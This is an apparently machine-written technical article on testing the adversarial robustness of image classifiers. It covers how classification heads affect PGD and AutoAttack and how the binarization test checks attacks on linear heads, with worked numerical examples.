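# Linear classification heads and the transfer of adversarial robustness tests to other kinds of head

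## Classification heads, attacks and tests of attacks

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Neural networks do this well on ordinary pictures, but a deliberate change too small for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Researchers mostly measure it by attacking the classifier, which means searching for changes that cause errors and counting how often the search fails.

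An attack's failure to find adversarial examples is weak evidence of robustness if the attack is poor, so the attack must be tested too. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes the binarization test for this purpose, designed mainly for networks whose last step is a linear function. Many classifiers have a different last step, and whether the test still works on them depends on what that step does.

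### Feature extractors and heads

Zimmermann and colleagues divide a classifier into two parts. The feature extractor, written f\*, is every layer except the last. It turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector v = f\*(x). The classification head g (also called the readout) turns v into a class. In a standard network the head is linear. It multiplies v by a matrix W and adds a vector b to get the logits, Wv + b, then picks the class with the largest logit.

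Suppose a network has two features and three classes, and a photograph of a cat produces v = (2, 1). An attacker then alters the photograph so that v becomes (1.6, 1.4).

| Class | Row of W | Entry of b | Logit at (2, 1) | Logit at (1.6, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| truck | (−1, −1) | 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Cat has the highest logit before the change but not after it. The cat and dog logits are equal wherever the first feature exceeds the second by 0.5. These points form a straight line, or a plane when there are more features. To get probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. At (2, 1), this gives about 0.62 for cat, 0.37 for dog and 0.01 for truck.

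A nearest-prototype head instead stores one point per class in feature space and picks the class whose point is closest to v. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, fixed these points, then trained the extractor to gather each class's features around its point.

An ensemble has several members and a decoding rule that combines their outputs. With error-correcting output codes, each member answers a yes-or-no question about the image, the answers form a bit string, and the decoder picks the class whose codeword differs from that string in the fewest places. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) explains that if every two codewords differ in at least θ places, the decoder still picks the right class when up to (θ − 1)/2 members, rounded down, are wrong.

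A k-nearest-neighbour head stores a set of labelled examples, finds the k closest to v and takes a vote among their labels. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) searched for neighbours at every layer of the network and treated disagreement among the neighbours' labels as a sign that the input might be adversarial.

Generative classifiers model what each class looks like, compute how likely the input is under each model, and choose the class with the highest likelihood. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) built one for handwritten digits in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The boundary between the extractor and the head is less obvious in such a design.

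### How an attack works

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines an adversarial example in the usual way, as an input x′ that is within a distance ε of a clean input x and that the classifier gets wrong. The inputs within that distance make up the ε-ball, the region an attack may search. Under the common ℓ∞ distance, the ball contains every image in which every pixel value is within ε of its value in x. A typical ε for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, is 8/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

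A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights and any defence, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, or even less. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation, following the principle from cryptography that nobody should rely on keeping a defence's workings secret.

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its step as

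x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL) ).

L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class. The attack starts at a point in the ε-ball, often a random one, and computes the gradient ∇ₓL, which shows whether to increase or decrease each pixel to raise the loss. It changes every pixel by a small amount α in that direction. If the result is outside the ball, the projection Π moves it to the nearest allowed point. The attack repeats these steps tens or hundreds of times, often from several starting points.

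The gradient passes through the head before it reaches the pixels. With the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability), the gradient at the features of a linear head is Wᵀ(p − e), where p holds the probabilities and e has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For the cat photograph this is roughly (−0.40, 0.36), so the attack tries to lower the first feature and raise the second, which moves the features towards the dog region. The extractor's derivatives convert this direction into changes of pixels. If the head's slope is zero, the gradient at the pixels is also zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

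A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after an attack. This is an upper bound on its true robustness, because the attack may have missed some mistakes. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated by PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 46%. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together. This led them to conjecture that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from their own MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

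### When an attack finds nothing

If PGD fails to find an adversarial example, the ball may contain none, or it may contain thousands that PGD missed. The measured robust accuracy is the same in both cases.

Defences have often seemed robust only because the attacks used to test them were weak. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference, all of them presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven seemed robust because of gradient masking, meaning that the model gives an attack no useful gradient even though adversarial examples exist. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on the attacker specified for each defence. The network of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

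The cat example shows how easily masking can arise. Multiplying W and b by 1,000 changes the logits to 2,000, 1,500 and −2,000. Every image keeps its class, so the adversarial examples are unchanged. But the probability of dog is now about exp(−500), which rounds to zero in single precision. So p equals e exactly, the gradient is zero, and PGD stays at its starting point.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained networks into this sort of saturation. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues attacked one such network through its logits instead of its probabilities, and its robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes zero gradients in networks trained on voting data and attributes them to floating-point arithmetic. The networks' confidence was often exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other.

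Masking takes other forms too. Some defences include a step with no derivative. The attacker can run that step normally and use a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Other defences add randomness, which makes any single gradient mostly noise, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. This method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). In very long computations, the gradient can become extremely small or extremely large. For a defence that passes images through a compression model, *Keep It Real* (2025) replaced the model's gradient with random noise and got comparable results, which suggests that the real gradient had been of little use to the attack.

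An attack redesigned in this way to target a particular defence is an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues think an evaluation without one has very limited value.

### Testing the attack

"Robustness test" can therefore mean an attack, which measures a model's robust accuracy, or a test of an attack, which checks whether that measurement can be trusted.

Most tests of attacks are passive: they leave the defended model unchanged and check the attack's results for signs of a problem. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, a larger ε does not increase the success rate, and an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images. The last should be impossible, because without a limit the attacker could replace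 the image with a picture of something else. Carlini and colleagues included these signs in a long checklist and warned that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient.

Pintor and colleagues automated much of this with six indicators. The right-hand column of the table is an inference from their definitions.

| Indicator | When it fires | What the head has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The loss gradient at the input is zero, or computing it causes an error | Differentiable scores |
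| Unstable predictions | Across 100 random points very near the input, the loss differs by 10% or more on average | A numerical loss |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless point | A predicted class |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten steps the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | A numerical loss that small steps can improve |
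| Transfer failure | The example fools a stand-in model but not the real one | A predicted class, and a workable stand-in |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | A predicted class |

The indicators can catch serious mistakes. One ensemble defence had been tested with only ten steps of PGD, and the indicator for incomplete optimisation fired on every sample. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero. The indicator for unconstrained failure also fired for all six of the more recent defences that Pintor and colleagues examined. This casts doubt on the published figures but doesn't show how far off they are.

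A defence that shows none of the five symptoms can still obfuscate its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested such a defence, which adds learned random noise to a network's weights. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with ε at 4/255, the plain network kept 50.94% robust accuracy against ten-step PGD and the noisy one 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, which suggests that the noise had made the gradients less useful to the attack without making the network safer.

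People still use passive checks to rule out masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs, and takes PGD's better results as confirmation that nearly all its models are free of masking (one, with a Laplace kernel, did show it). PGD has a problem if SPSA does better, but the opposite result doesn't rule out masking, because both attacks may still be weak.

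Active tests avoid this problem by changing the model. The tester plants an adversarial example at a known place in the ε-ball and runs the same attack again. If the attack finds nothing, the attack is at fault, because an adversarial example is known to exist. Carlini and colleagues had already advised testing new attacks on deliberately broken models. The binarization test builds such a model from the defence itself by keeping f\* and replacing the head with a two-class head that misclassifies the planted example. It works whether or not the attack uses gradients, whereas the indicators of Pintor and colleagues examine only gradient-based attacks. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for an attack to be reliable, since the attack may find the planted example and still miss others in the original model. If an attack fails the test, it is unreliable, but the defence may still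 be robust.

### What the tests take for granted about the head

The checks that need only a predicted class apply to any head. The rest assume scores that vary smoothly with the features, but a k-nearest-neighbour vote stays constant until one neighbour replaces another, then jumps. The first indicator would correctly flag this at once, but it would not test whether the smooth loss that the attacker then substitutes for the vote is a good one.

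An attack tuned to the usual kind of head can fail on a different kind, even one with smooth scores. Pintor and colleagues found this with a defence whose head is a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which gives inputs far from the training data low scores for every class. They tried two versions of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, that differed only in their loss. The version using cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 2%. The other version used a loss that divides by a difference between scores. Because the scores were nearly equal, this loss saturated and the attack left robust accuracy at 20%.

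An active test also needs a replacement head of the same kind as the original. The replacement must classify the clean image correctly and the planted example incorrectly, and it must be about as hard to attack as the original. For a linear head, the tester can get one by fitting a new W and b to two groups of feature vectors. Zimmermann and colleagues say that other kinds of head need a replacement built on their own mechanism. They think this is conceivable for k-nearest neighbours but may be impossible for classifiers that compare generative likelihoods. For each kind of head, the tester therefore needs to find out which of these properties it has and whether a test can work without the ones it lacks.

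## What AutoAttack requires of a classification head

AutoAttack is a suite of four attacks for testing new defences, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for robustness benchmarking. Croce and Hein (2020) built it, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, because ordinary PGD leaves the evaluator with choices that are easy to get wrong, above all the step size and the loss. AutoAttack fixes those choices in advance. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

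AutoAttack treats a classifier as a function from pixels to a list of class scores. It doesn't check whether a linear head produced those scores, but each of its attacks relies on properties that a linear head has and other heads may lack.

### APGD and its two losses

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which is PGD with an automatic step size. APGD runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε, which is large enough to cross the ball, and checks the loss at set points along the way. If the loss rose in fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check, or if the best loss has stalled, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. The head therefore has to provide a gradient and a loss that changes often enough for APGD to compare one step with the next.

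The first version of APGD uses cross-entropy, which works with two or more classes but depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues and found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate result. Without that correction, APGD with cross-entropy left the network at 79.67% robust accuracy, while the full suite reduced it to 40.22%.

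The second version uses the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), a loss designed to ignore scale. Write z_y for the logit of the true class, and z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on for the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

The numerator is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. For the cat photograph, with logits 2.0, 1.5 and −2.0, the loss is −0.5/4.0 = −0.125. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −500/4,000, which is the same loss, and adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either. A positive loss means that the classifier is wrong, as with the altered photograph, where the logits are 1.9 for dog and 1.6 for cat and the loss is 0.3/3.9, or about 0.08.

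AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss uses the third-largest logit, so it is undefined for two classes. If the second-largest logit were used instead, the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero until the predicted class changed. For example, logits of 2.0 and 1.5 would give −0.5/0.5 = −1, and logits of 1.8 and 1.7 would give −0.1/0.1 = −1.

AutoAttack actually uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class t:

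Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

This needs a fourth class because the basic denominator can make the loss constant. Suppose the example also includes "ship", with a logit of −3.0, and the attack targets truck, which ranks third. With the basic denominator, the loss would be −4.0/4.0 = −1 for as long as cat ranked first and truck third. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator gives a loss of −4.0/4.5, or about −0.89, which changes as truck's logit rises.

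By default the attack tries nine targets, the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, so the standard settings require at least ten classes. Croce and Hein preferred the targeted form because it gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models outside MNIST, but it is slower. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) proposes an untargeted variant that takes less compute and reports that it is almost as effective.

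Neither form of DLR can run on a two-class head, such as the replacement head in the binarization test. The evaluator can instead use cross-entropy or the Carlini–Wagner loss, −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i, which is the largest other logit minus the true class's logit. The Carlini–Wagner loss grows with the logits, but PGD under the ℓ∞ distance uses only the sign of the gradient, so the scale matters only when numbers overflow or round to zero. In Croce and Hein's comparison under ℓ∞, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21% worse than DLR on some models and never more than 5% better.

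### FAB and Square

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that alters the class, where APGD looks for any such change within ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, approximate the boundary between the true class c and another class l by a flat surface. They estimate the distance to it as

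|z_l − z_c| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_c‖.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values. FAB repeatedly moves to the estimated boundary, with a pull back towards the clean image.

Suppose for simplicity that an attacker could alter the two cat features directly. The dog logit is 0.5 below the cat logit, and the difference between their gradients is (−1, 1), so the estimated distance is 0.5/2 = 0.25. Lowering the first feature and raising the second by 0.25 gives (1.75, 1.25), where both logits are 1.75. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives 500/2,000, which is the same distance. FAB therefore needs the gradients of the individual scores, but their scale does not matter and two classes are enough.

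Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps a change only if the loss improves, for up to 5,000 queries. It also works with two classes. It needs scores fine-grained enough to distinguish which of two failed attempts came closer to succeeding.

AutoAttack combines several attacks because most of them fail badly on some model. Croce and Hein compared each attack with the best single attack on the same model. Cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 percentage points behind, Square up to 70 and FAB up to 59, but targeted APGD was never more than 12 behind. On a defence by Xiao and colleagues, FAB found no adversarial examples. Targeted APGD reduced robust accuracy to 32.34%, while Square, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A gradient-free attack doing better than gradient-based ones is a common sign of gradient masking.

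### Other outputs in place of logits

An evaluator with a different kind of head could simply pass AutoAttack whatever numbers the head produces. The formulas above determine what happens next.

| Scores passed to the suite | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD, DLR (four or more classes) | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of moderate size | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Very large logits | Gradient rounds to zero | Works | Works | Works |
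| Probabilities, unsaturated | Works, with a weaker gradient | Works, but depends on scale | Works | Works |
| Probabilities rounded to 0 and 1 | No gradient | No gradient | Divides by zero | No signal until the scores change |
| Neighbour vote counts | No gradient | No gradient | Divides by zero | A signal only when a neighbour changes |
| Negative squared distances | Works unless the distances are large | Works | Works | Works |

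A nearest-neighbour head with k = 10 might count six votes for cat and four for dog. The basic DLR loss is then −2/6, and cross-entropy is also well defined. But the votes are constant until a neighbour changes, so APGD gets a zero gradient from either loss, and FAB's distance estimate is 2/0, which is undefined. Square can run because it needs no gradient, but it keeps only patches that improve its loss. Most patches change no votes, so Square keeps restarting from the same image and its search is close to random guessing.

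Passing probabilities instead of logits is a harder mistake to notice, because the attacks still run and return a plausible number. At the original scale, the cat photograph's probabilities are 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, which give a basic DLR of −0.40. Doubling the logits before the softmax changes it to −0.63. Multiplying them by 1,000 makes the probabilities round to 1, 0 and 0, and the loss is stuck at −1. DLR's scale invariance doesn't help, because the softmax has already rounded the values. AutoAttack's cross-entropy loss also applies a second softmax, which flattens the original probabilities to 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. The remedy is to pass the logits, or log-probabilities computed directly from them, since taking logarithms after the rounding can't recover the lost differences. Log-probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, so DLR returns to −0.125.

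Negative squared distances look least like a linear head but turn out to be one. Let the prototypes be (3, 0) for cat, (0, 3) for dog and (−3, −3) for truck. At v = (2, 1) the scores are −2, −8 and −41. For a prototype c, the score expands to

−‖v − c‖² = 2c·v − ‖c‖² − ‖v‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax, in DLR and in FAB's differences. The remaining terms form a linear head with rows 2c and offsets −‖c‖².

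Scores of large magnitude can make an attack that uses cross-entropy fail. Multiplying all the features and prototypes by ten changes the scores to −200, −800 and −4,100. Cross-entropy then loses its gradient, as it does with very large logits, while the basic DLR stays at −0.15. Croce and Hein's results for one of the prototype networks of Pang and colleagues fit this pattern. Its robust accuracy was 89.48% under cross-entropy APGD but zero under targeted APGD and under FAB.

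### Working round a head without gradients

Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class. A typical one starts from an image that the classifier assigns to another class, such as a photograph of a dog, and moves it step by step towards the clean cat photograph while checking that the prediction is still wrong. If the image gets within ε of the cat photograph and is still misclassified, it is an adversarial example. Flat vote counts do not hinder this kind of attack, because it depends only on where the prediction changes.

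*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* describes gradient-based attacks as fast but brittle, and attacks based on scores or decisions as fairly reliable but slow. An attack that uses only the class label gets little information from each query, so it needs many queries to work out which way the decision boundary runs. With a neighbour head, every query requires another search of the reference set. An evaluator who stops the attack too soon will overestimate robustness, and even a long run can follow one stretch of the boundary and miss a closer one elsewhere.

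The other workaround is a surrogate linear head. The evaluator freezes f\*, trains a linear head on its features with the usual labels, and runs AutoAttack on the combination. The evaluator then tests the resulting images on the original classifier and counts only those it misclassifies as adversarial examples. This has an advantage over attacking an unrelated network because the gradients pass through the real extractor. Features are also a promising target. *LAFEAT*, a paper on attacks through a network's internal features, reports that defences trained to resist PGD can fail badly against such attacks. But that doesn't show that the altered features will fool a different head.

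Images that fool the surrogate may well not fool the original classifier. The altered cat photograph at (1.6, 1.4) fools the linear head from the earlier example. Suppose the original classifier takes a vote among three neighbours, and the nearest stored examples are cats at (1.8, 1.2) and (1.7, 1.1) and a dog at (1.2, 1.9). The vote is two to one for cat, so the attack fails. FAB's results should transfer worst, since they lie almost exactly on the surrogate's boundary. APGD can push further past it, though perhaps in a direction that brings in no new neighbours. If many images transfer, the evaluator has found real errors, but if few do, the head may be robust or the surrogate may be a poor match, and the evaluator can't tell which from the success rate. Attacks built for neighbour votes avoid this mismatch by approximating the vote itself.

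### Warnings and entry conditions

AutoAttack's code checks for unsuitable models. Before attacking, it tests whether repeated runs on the same images give different outputs, whether the outputs look like probabilities, whether the model appears to run an optimisation while predicting, and whether there are enough classes for the chosen losses. Early versions lacked the last check and crashed with an obscure indexing error when there were too few classes. The code can also report images whose gradient is exactly zero. After the attacks, it checks whether Square lowered robust accuracy further than the other attacks had, which may mean that the gradients were misleading.

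These checks detect only symptoms, so the obvious fix may not suit the head. For example, a neighbour head that outputs vote shares would trigger the warning about probabilities, but taking logarithms would not help, because the logarithm of a vote share is as flat as the share itself.

AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised models, which runs two untargeted APGD attacks, each averaging its gradient over 20 draws. Croce and Hein left out FAB because the adversarial examples it finds lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make the model classify them correctly again.

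RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, handles the problem by restricting entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, accept only defences whose gradients with respect to the input are in general non-zero, whose predictions involve no randomness, and which run no optimisation loop. They exclude other defences because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust, but they make an exception for defences with provable guarantees. The models in their software package date from 2024 or earlier, and the best listed for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The leaderboard is still in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the standard tool behind it.

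None of the three conditions requires a linear head. A prototype head with squared distances can meet all three. A nearest-neighbour vote fails the first, and a classifier that searches for the best explanation of each image fails the third.

### A fixed suite or an adaptive attack

The main argument for a fixed suite is its record. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models without tuning it for any of them. For all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes the suite's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. Croce and colleagues add that adaptive evaluations are time-consuming and by definition not standardised, so their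 results are hard to rank.

People change AutoAttack even though it is a fixed suite. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as ineffective on its models, cuts the attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses a quarter of the test images. Its robust accuracies are about 0.5% above those on the leaderboard, a small difference that can still matter when comparing neighbouring entries.

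A known, fixed suite of attacks can miss whatever is peculiar to a defence, which is the argument for adaptive attacks. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) holds that attacks designed with full knowledge of the architecture are crucial, and warns that black-box attacks such as Square can be weak against randomised ensembles. Adaptive AutoAttack, a tool mentioned in *Adversarial Frontiers*, automates some of this adaptation by tuning attacks to the model. On ten of the 24 defences its developers tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the fixed suite.

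The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the ultimate attack, and Croce and colleagues welcome adaptive results, especially where AutoAttack has flagged a possible overestimate. Their case for mostly doing without adaptive attacks depends on the defence meeting the entry conditions. A head that classifies by a vote among neighbours does not meet them, so its evaluator has to design an attack and find a way to check whether it is effective.

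## The binarization test for linear heads

An attack designed for one particular defence lacks the track record of a standard suite, so the attack itself needs checking. The binarization test runs it on a modified copy of the defence for which an adversarial example is certain to exist within the ε-ball. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a robustness claim to a theorem and the evaluation behind it to a proof. A mistake in the proof removes the reason for believing the theorem, even though the theorem may still be true. The test is meant to reveal such mistakes in an evaluation, and it takes much less work than breaking the defence.

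### Building the modified classifier

The tester builds a new classifier for each test image. To do this, the tester draws many random images from inside the ε-ball around the clean image x_c. These images and x_c itself are the inner points. The tester then draws one or more boundary points, which are random images exactly ε away from x_c. Usually there is only one boundary point, which is the planted example.

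All these images go through the unchanged feature extractor f\*. The tester labels the inner points' feature vectors as class 0 and the planted example's as class 1, then trains a linear head to separate them. With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters, so the head amounts to a single score,

s(v) = w · v + b,

where w is a list of weights and b, the bias, is a single number. The head picks class 1 if the score is positive and class 0 otherwise. The original classes, such as cat and dog, play no further part.

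The head has to classify every training point correctly, so that the new classifier puts x_c in class 0 and the planted example in class 1. The two images are within ε of each other, so the planted example is an adversarial example by definition. If no linear head classifies every point correctly, the tester skips the image. Zimmermann and colleagues skipped only a few images, all with one defence that makes random choices while predicting, and they attribute the failures to that randomness.

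Suppose the inner points are the cat photograph from the earlier sections, with features (2, 1), and two others, and the planted example has features (1.6, 1.4). The weights w = (−1, 1) separate the planted example from the inner points for any bias between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Image | Features | w · v | Score with b = 0.5 | Score with b = 0.2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | (2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.7994 |
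| Inner point | (1.9, 1.1) | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5994 |
| Inner point | (2.1, 0.9) | −1.2 | −0.7 | −0.9994 |
| Planted example | (1.6, 1.4) | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0006 |

Finally, the tester multiplies w and b by a common factor so that the new logits cover about the same range as the original ones. This doesn't move the decision boundary, but it preserves a fault that the test should detect. If very large logits leave PGD without a gradient on the real defence, a replacement head with moderate logits would restore the gradient, and an attack that is useless against the real defence would pass the test.

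### Scoring the attack

The tester now runs the original attack on each modified classifier, keeping its settings as far as possible. An attack that uses the DLR loss needs a different loss, because DLR is undefined for two classes. The attack succeeds if it finds any image in the ε-ball that the new head puts in class 1, whether or not that image is the planted example. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

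A high score means little if the test is easy, so the tester also attacks each modified classifier by random guessing. The success rate of random guessing, called the R-ASR, measures how easy the test is. In principle, random guessing gets about as many tries as the attack being tested makes queries. Zimmermann and colleagues used 400 tries per image, half from the interior of the ball and half from its corners. Under the ℓ∞ distance the ball is a box, and a corner is an image in which every pixel value has moved by exactly ε.

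The tester can adjust the difficulty in several ways. More inner points make the test harder, because the head learns to put more of the ball in class 0. More planted examples make it easier. The finest control is κ, which sets how close the decision boundary lies to the planted example. In the table, the nearest inner point has w · v = −0.8 and the planted example has −0.2. With κ = 0.5 the boundary is halfway between them, which corresponds to b = 0.5. With κ = 0.999 it is 99.9% of the way to the planted example, and b is 0.2006. (Zimmermann and colleagues word their definition in a way that, read literally, runs in the opposite direction, but they state that a larger κ brings the boundary closer to the planted example.)

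The experiments used these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Test images | 512, chosen at random from the CIFAR-10 test set |
| ε, under the ℓ∞ distance | 8/255 (0.01 for one defence) |
| Inner points | 999 (9,999 for one defence), plus the clean image |
| Boundary points | 1 (10 for one defence), from the corners of the box |
| Gap between inner points and the surface of the box | 5% of ε |
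| κ | 0.999 |
| Pass mark | A test score of 0.95 |

Choosing the difficulty takes judgement, because any attack passes a test that is too easy and a good attack may fail one that is too hard. In a test that is too hard, finding the planted example may be more difficult than finding an adversarial example in the real defence. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. An attack that never reaches that rate fails the test. Otherwise, the tester compares the attack's score with the R-ASR at the same setting, and the attack passes only if the gap is large.

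This procedure is biased towards the attack because the tester keeps relaxing the test until the attack does well. The comparison with the R-ASR is the only safeguard, and Zimmermann and colleagues don't say how large the gap has to be. In their experiments, they instead adjusted the test until random guessing no longer succeeded too often. Anyone who publishes a test score should therefore also publish the R-ASR and the settings.

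Scores near the pass mark are also uncertain. With 512 images and a true success rate of 95%, the measured rate has a standard error of about one percentage point, so an attack that scores 0.94 and one that scores 0.96 may be equally good. Zimmermann and colleagues gave no error bars, but most of their conclusions don't depend on such small differences, because the scores they quote for flawed attacks are far below 0.95.

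### What the linear head makes possible

The test depends on four properties of linear heads. Zimmermann and colleagues present the test as an empirical method and prove no theorems about it, but the properties follow from elementary geometry.

A linear head can separate the planted example from the inner points exactly when the planted example's features lie outside the convex hull of the inner points' features. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those features, with weights that add up to 1, none of them negative. The score of a weighted average of feature vectors is the same weighted average of their scores. So if the planted example lies in the hull and every inner point has a negative score, the planted example has a negative score too. In the cat example, features of (2, 1) for the planted example would have made the test impossible, because the clean photograph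 has the same features.

The convex hull of a thousand random points in a plane contains nearly everything near their centre, but in a space with several hundred features, another random point would usually fall outside the hull. This is probably why Zimmermann and colleagues so rarely had to skip an image.

The tester can adjust the difficulty by changing only the bias b. This shifts the boundary parallel to itself without changing w, and the head still classifies every training point correctly as long as the boundary stays between the nearest inner point and the planted example. The tester can therefore train the head once and then set κ to any value between 0 and 1.

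Training the head also takes little compute. The extractor stays fixed, so the tester computes each feature vector only once. Each image requires 1,001 passes through the network, for 999 inner points, the clean image and one planted example, so 512 images require about half a million. Fitting the head is then a small problem with one unknown per feature plus the bias. Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 2,500 hours on consumer graphics cards for all their experiments, including attacks.

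Lastly, a linear head passes gradients on. If J is the matrix of the extractor's derivatives at x, the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels is Jᵀw. The weights are constant and not all zero, so the head never blocks the gradient by itself. J is also the same matrix as in the original defence. If PGD can't make progress on the modified classifier, the cause is in the extractor, the scale of the logits or the attack's own code, all of which are also present in the original evaluation. If the head could block gradients, a failed test might only reflect the tester's choice of head.

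### An example without a network

The test is easiest to follow when the extractor returns its input unchanged, so that f\*(x) = x and the features are the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. The planted example x_b is a corner of the box, so each of its values is either ε above or ε below the corresponding value in x_c. For simplicity, pixel values here may fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

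A natural choice of weights is w = x_b − x_c, whose entries are all +ε or −ε. For any image x, the product w · (x − x_c) measures how far x has moved from the clean image x_c towards the planted image x_b. At x = x_b, each of the 3,072 terms in the product equals ε², so the total is 3072ε².

An inner point moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε. Each term of the product then has mean 0 and variance ε⁴/3, so the sum has mean 0, variance 1024ε⁴ and standard deviation 32ε². Leaving a gap of 5% at the surface reduces the standard deviation to about 30ε². The planted example is 96 standard deviations from the average inner point, while the furthest of 999 inner points will typically be a little over three standard deviations out, at about 104ε². The planted example is therefore well outside the hull, and the head separates it by a wide margin.

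With κ = 0.999 the boundary is at about 3069ε². A corner that differs from x_b in one value reaches 3070ε² and still counts as adversarial, but one that differs in two reaches only 3068ε² and does not. A random guesser would therefore have to get at least 3,071 of 3,072 signs right, which will never happen in 400 tries. With κ = 0.5 it would need about 76% of the signs, which is also out of reach because a random corner almost always has between 47% and 53% of them right.

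PGD can reach the planted example x_b from x_c in a single signed step of size ε, because the gradient of the score is w and the sign of each entry of w shows which way that pixel value moved. An attack that can query scores but not gradients could test the pixel values one at a time, using about 3,072 queries.

In this example, the gap between an attack with working gradients and random guessing is the largest possible, with a test score of 1 and an R-ASR of 0. A deep network distorts the ball as it maps pixels to features, which can shrink the gap in two ways. PGD may follow a misleading gradient and miss the planted example. Random guessing may also succeed more often if the extractor responds to the strength of the noise as well as its pattern, so that different corners of the box produce similar features. Zimmermann and colleagues found that drawing half the guesses from corners raised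 the R-ASR significantly, which would not happen if the features were just pixels.

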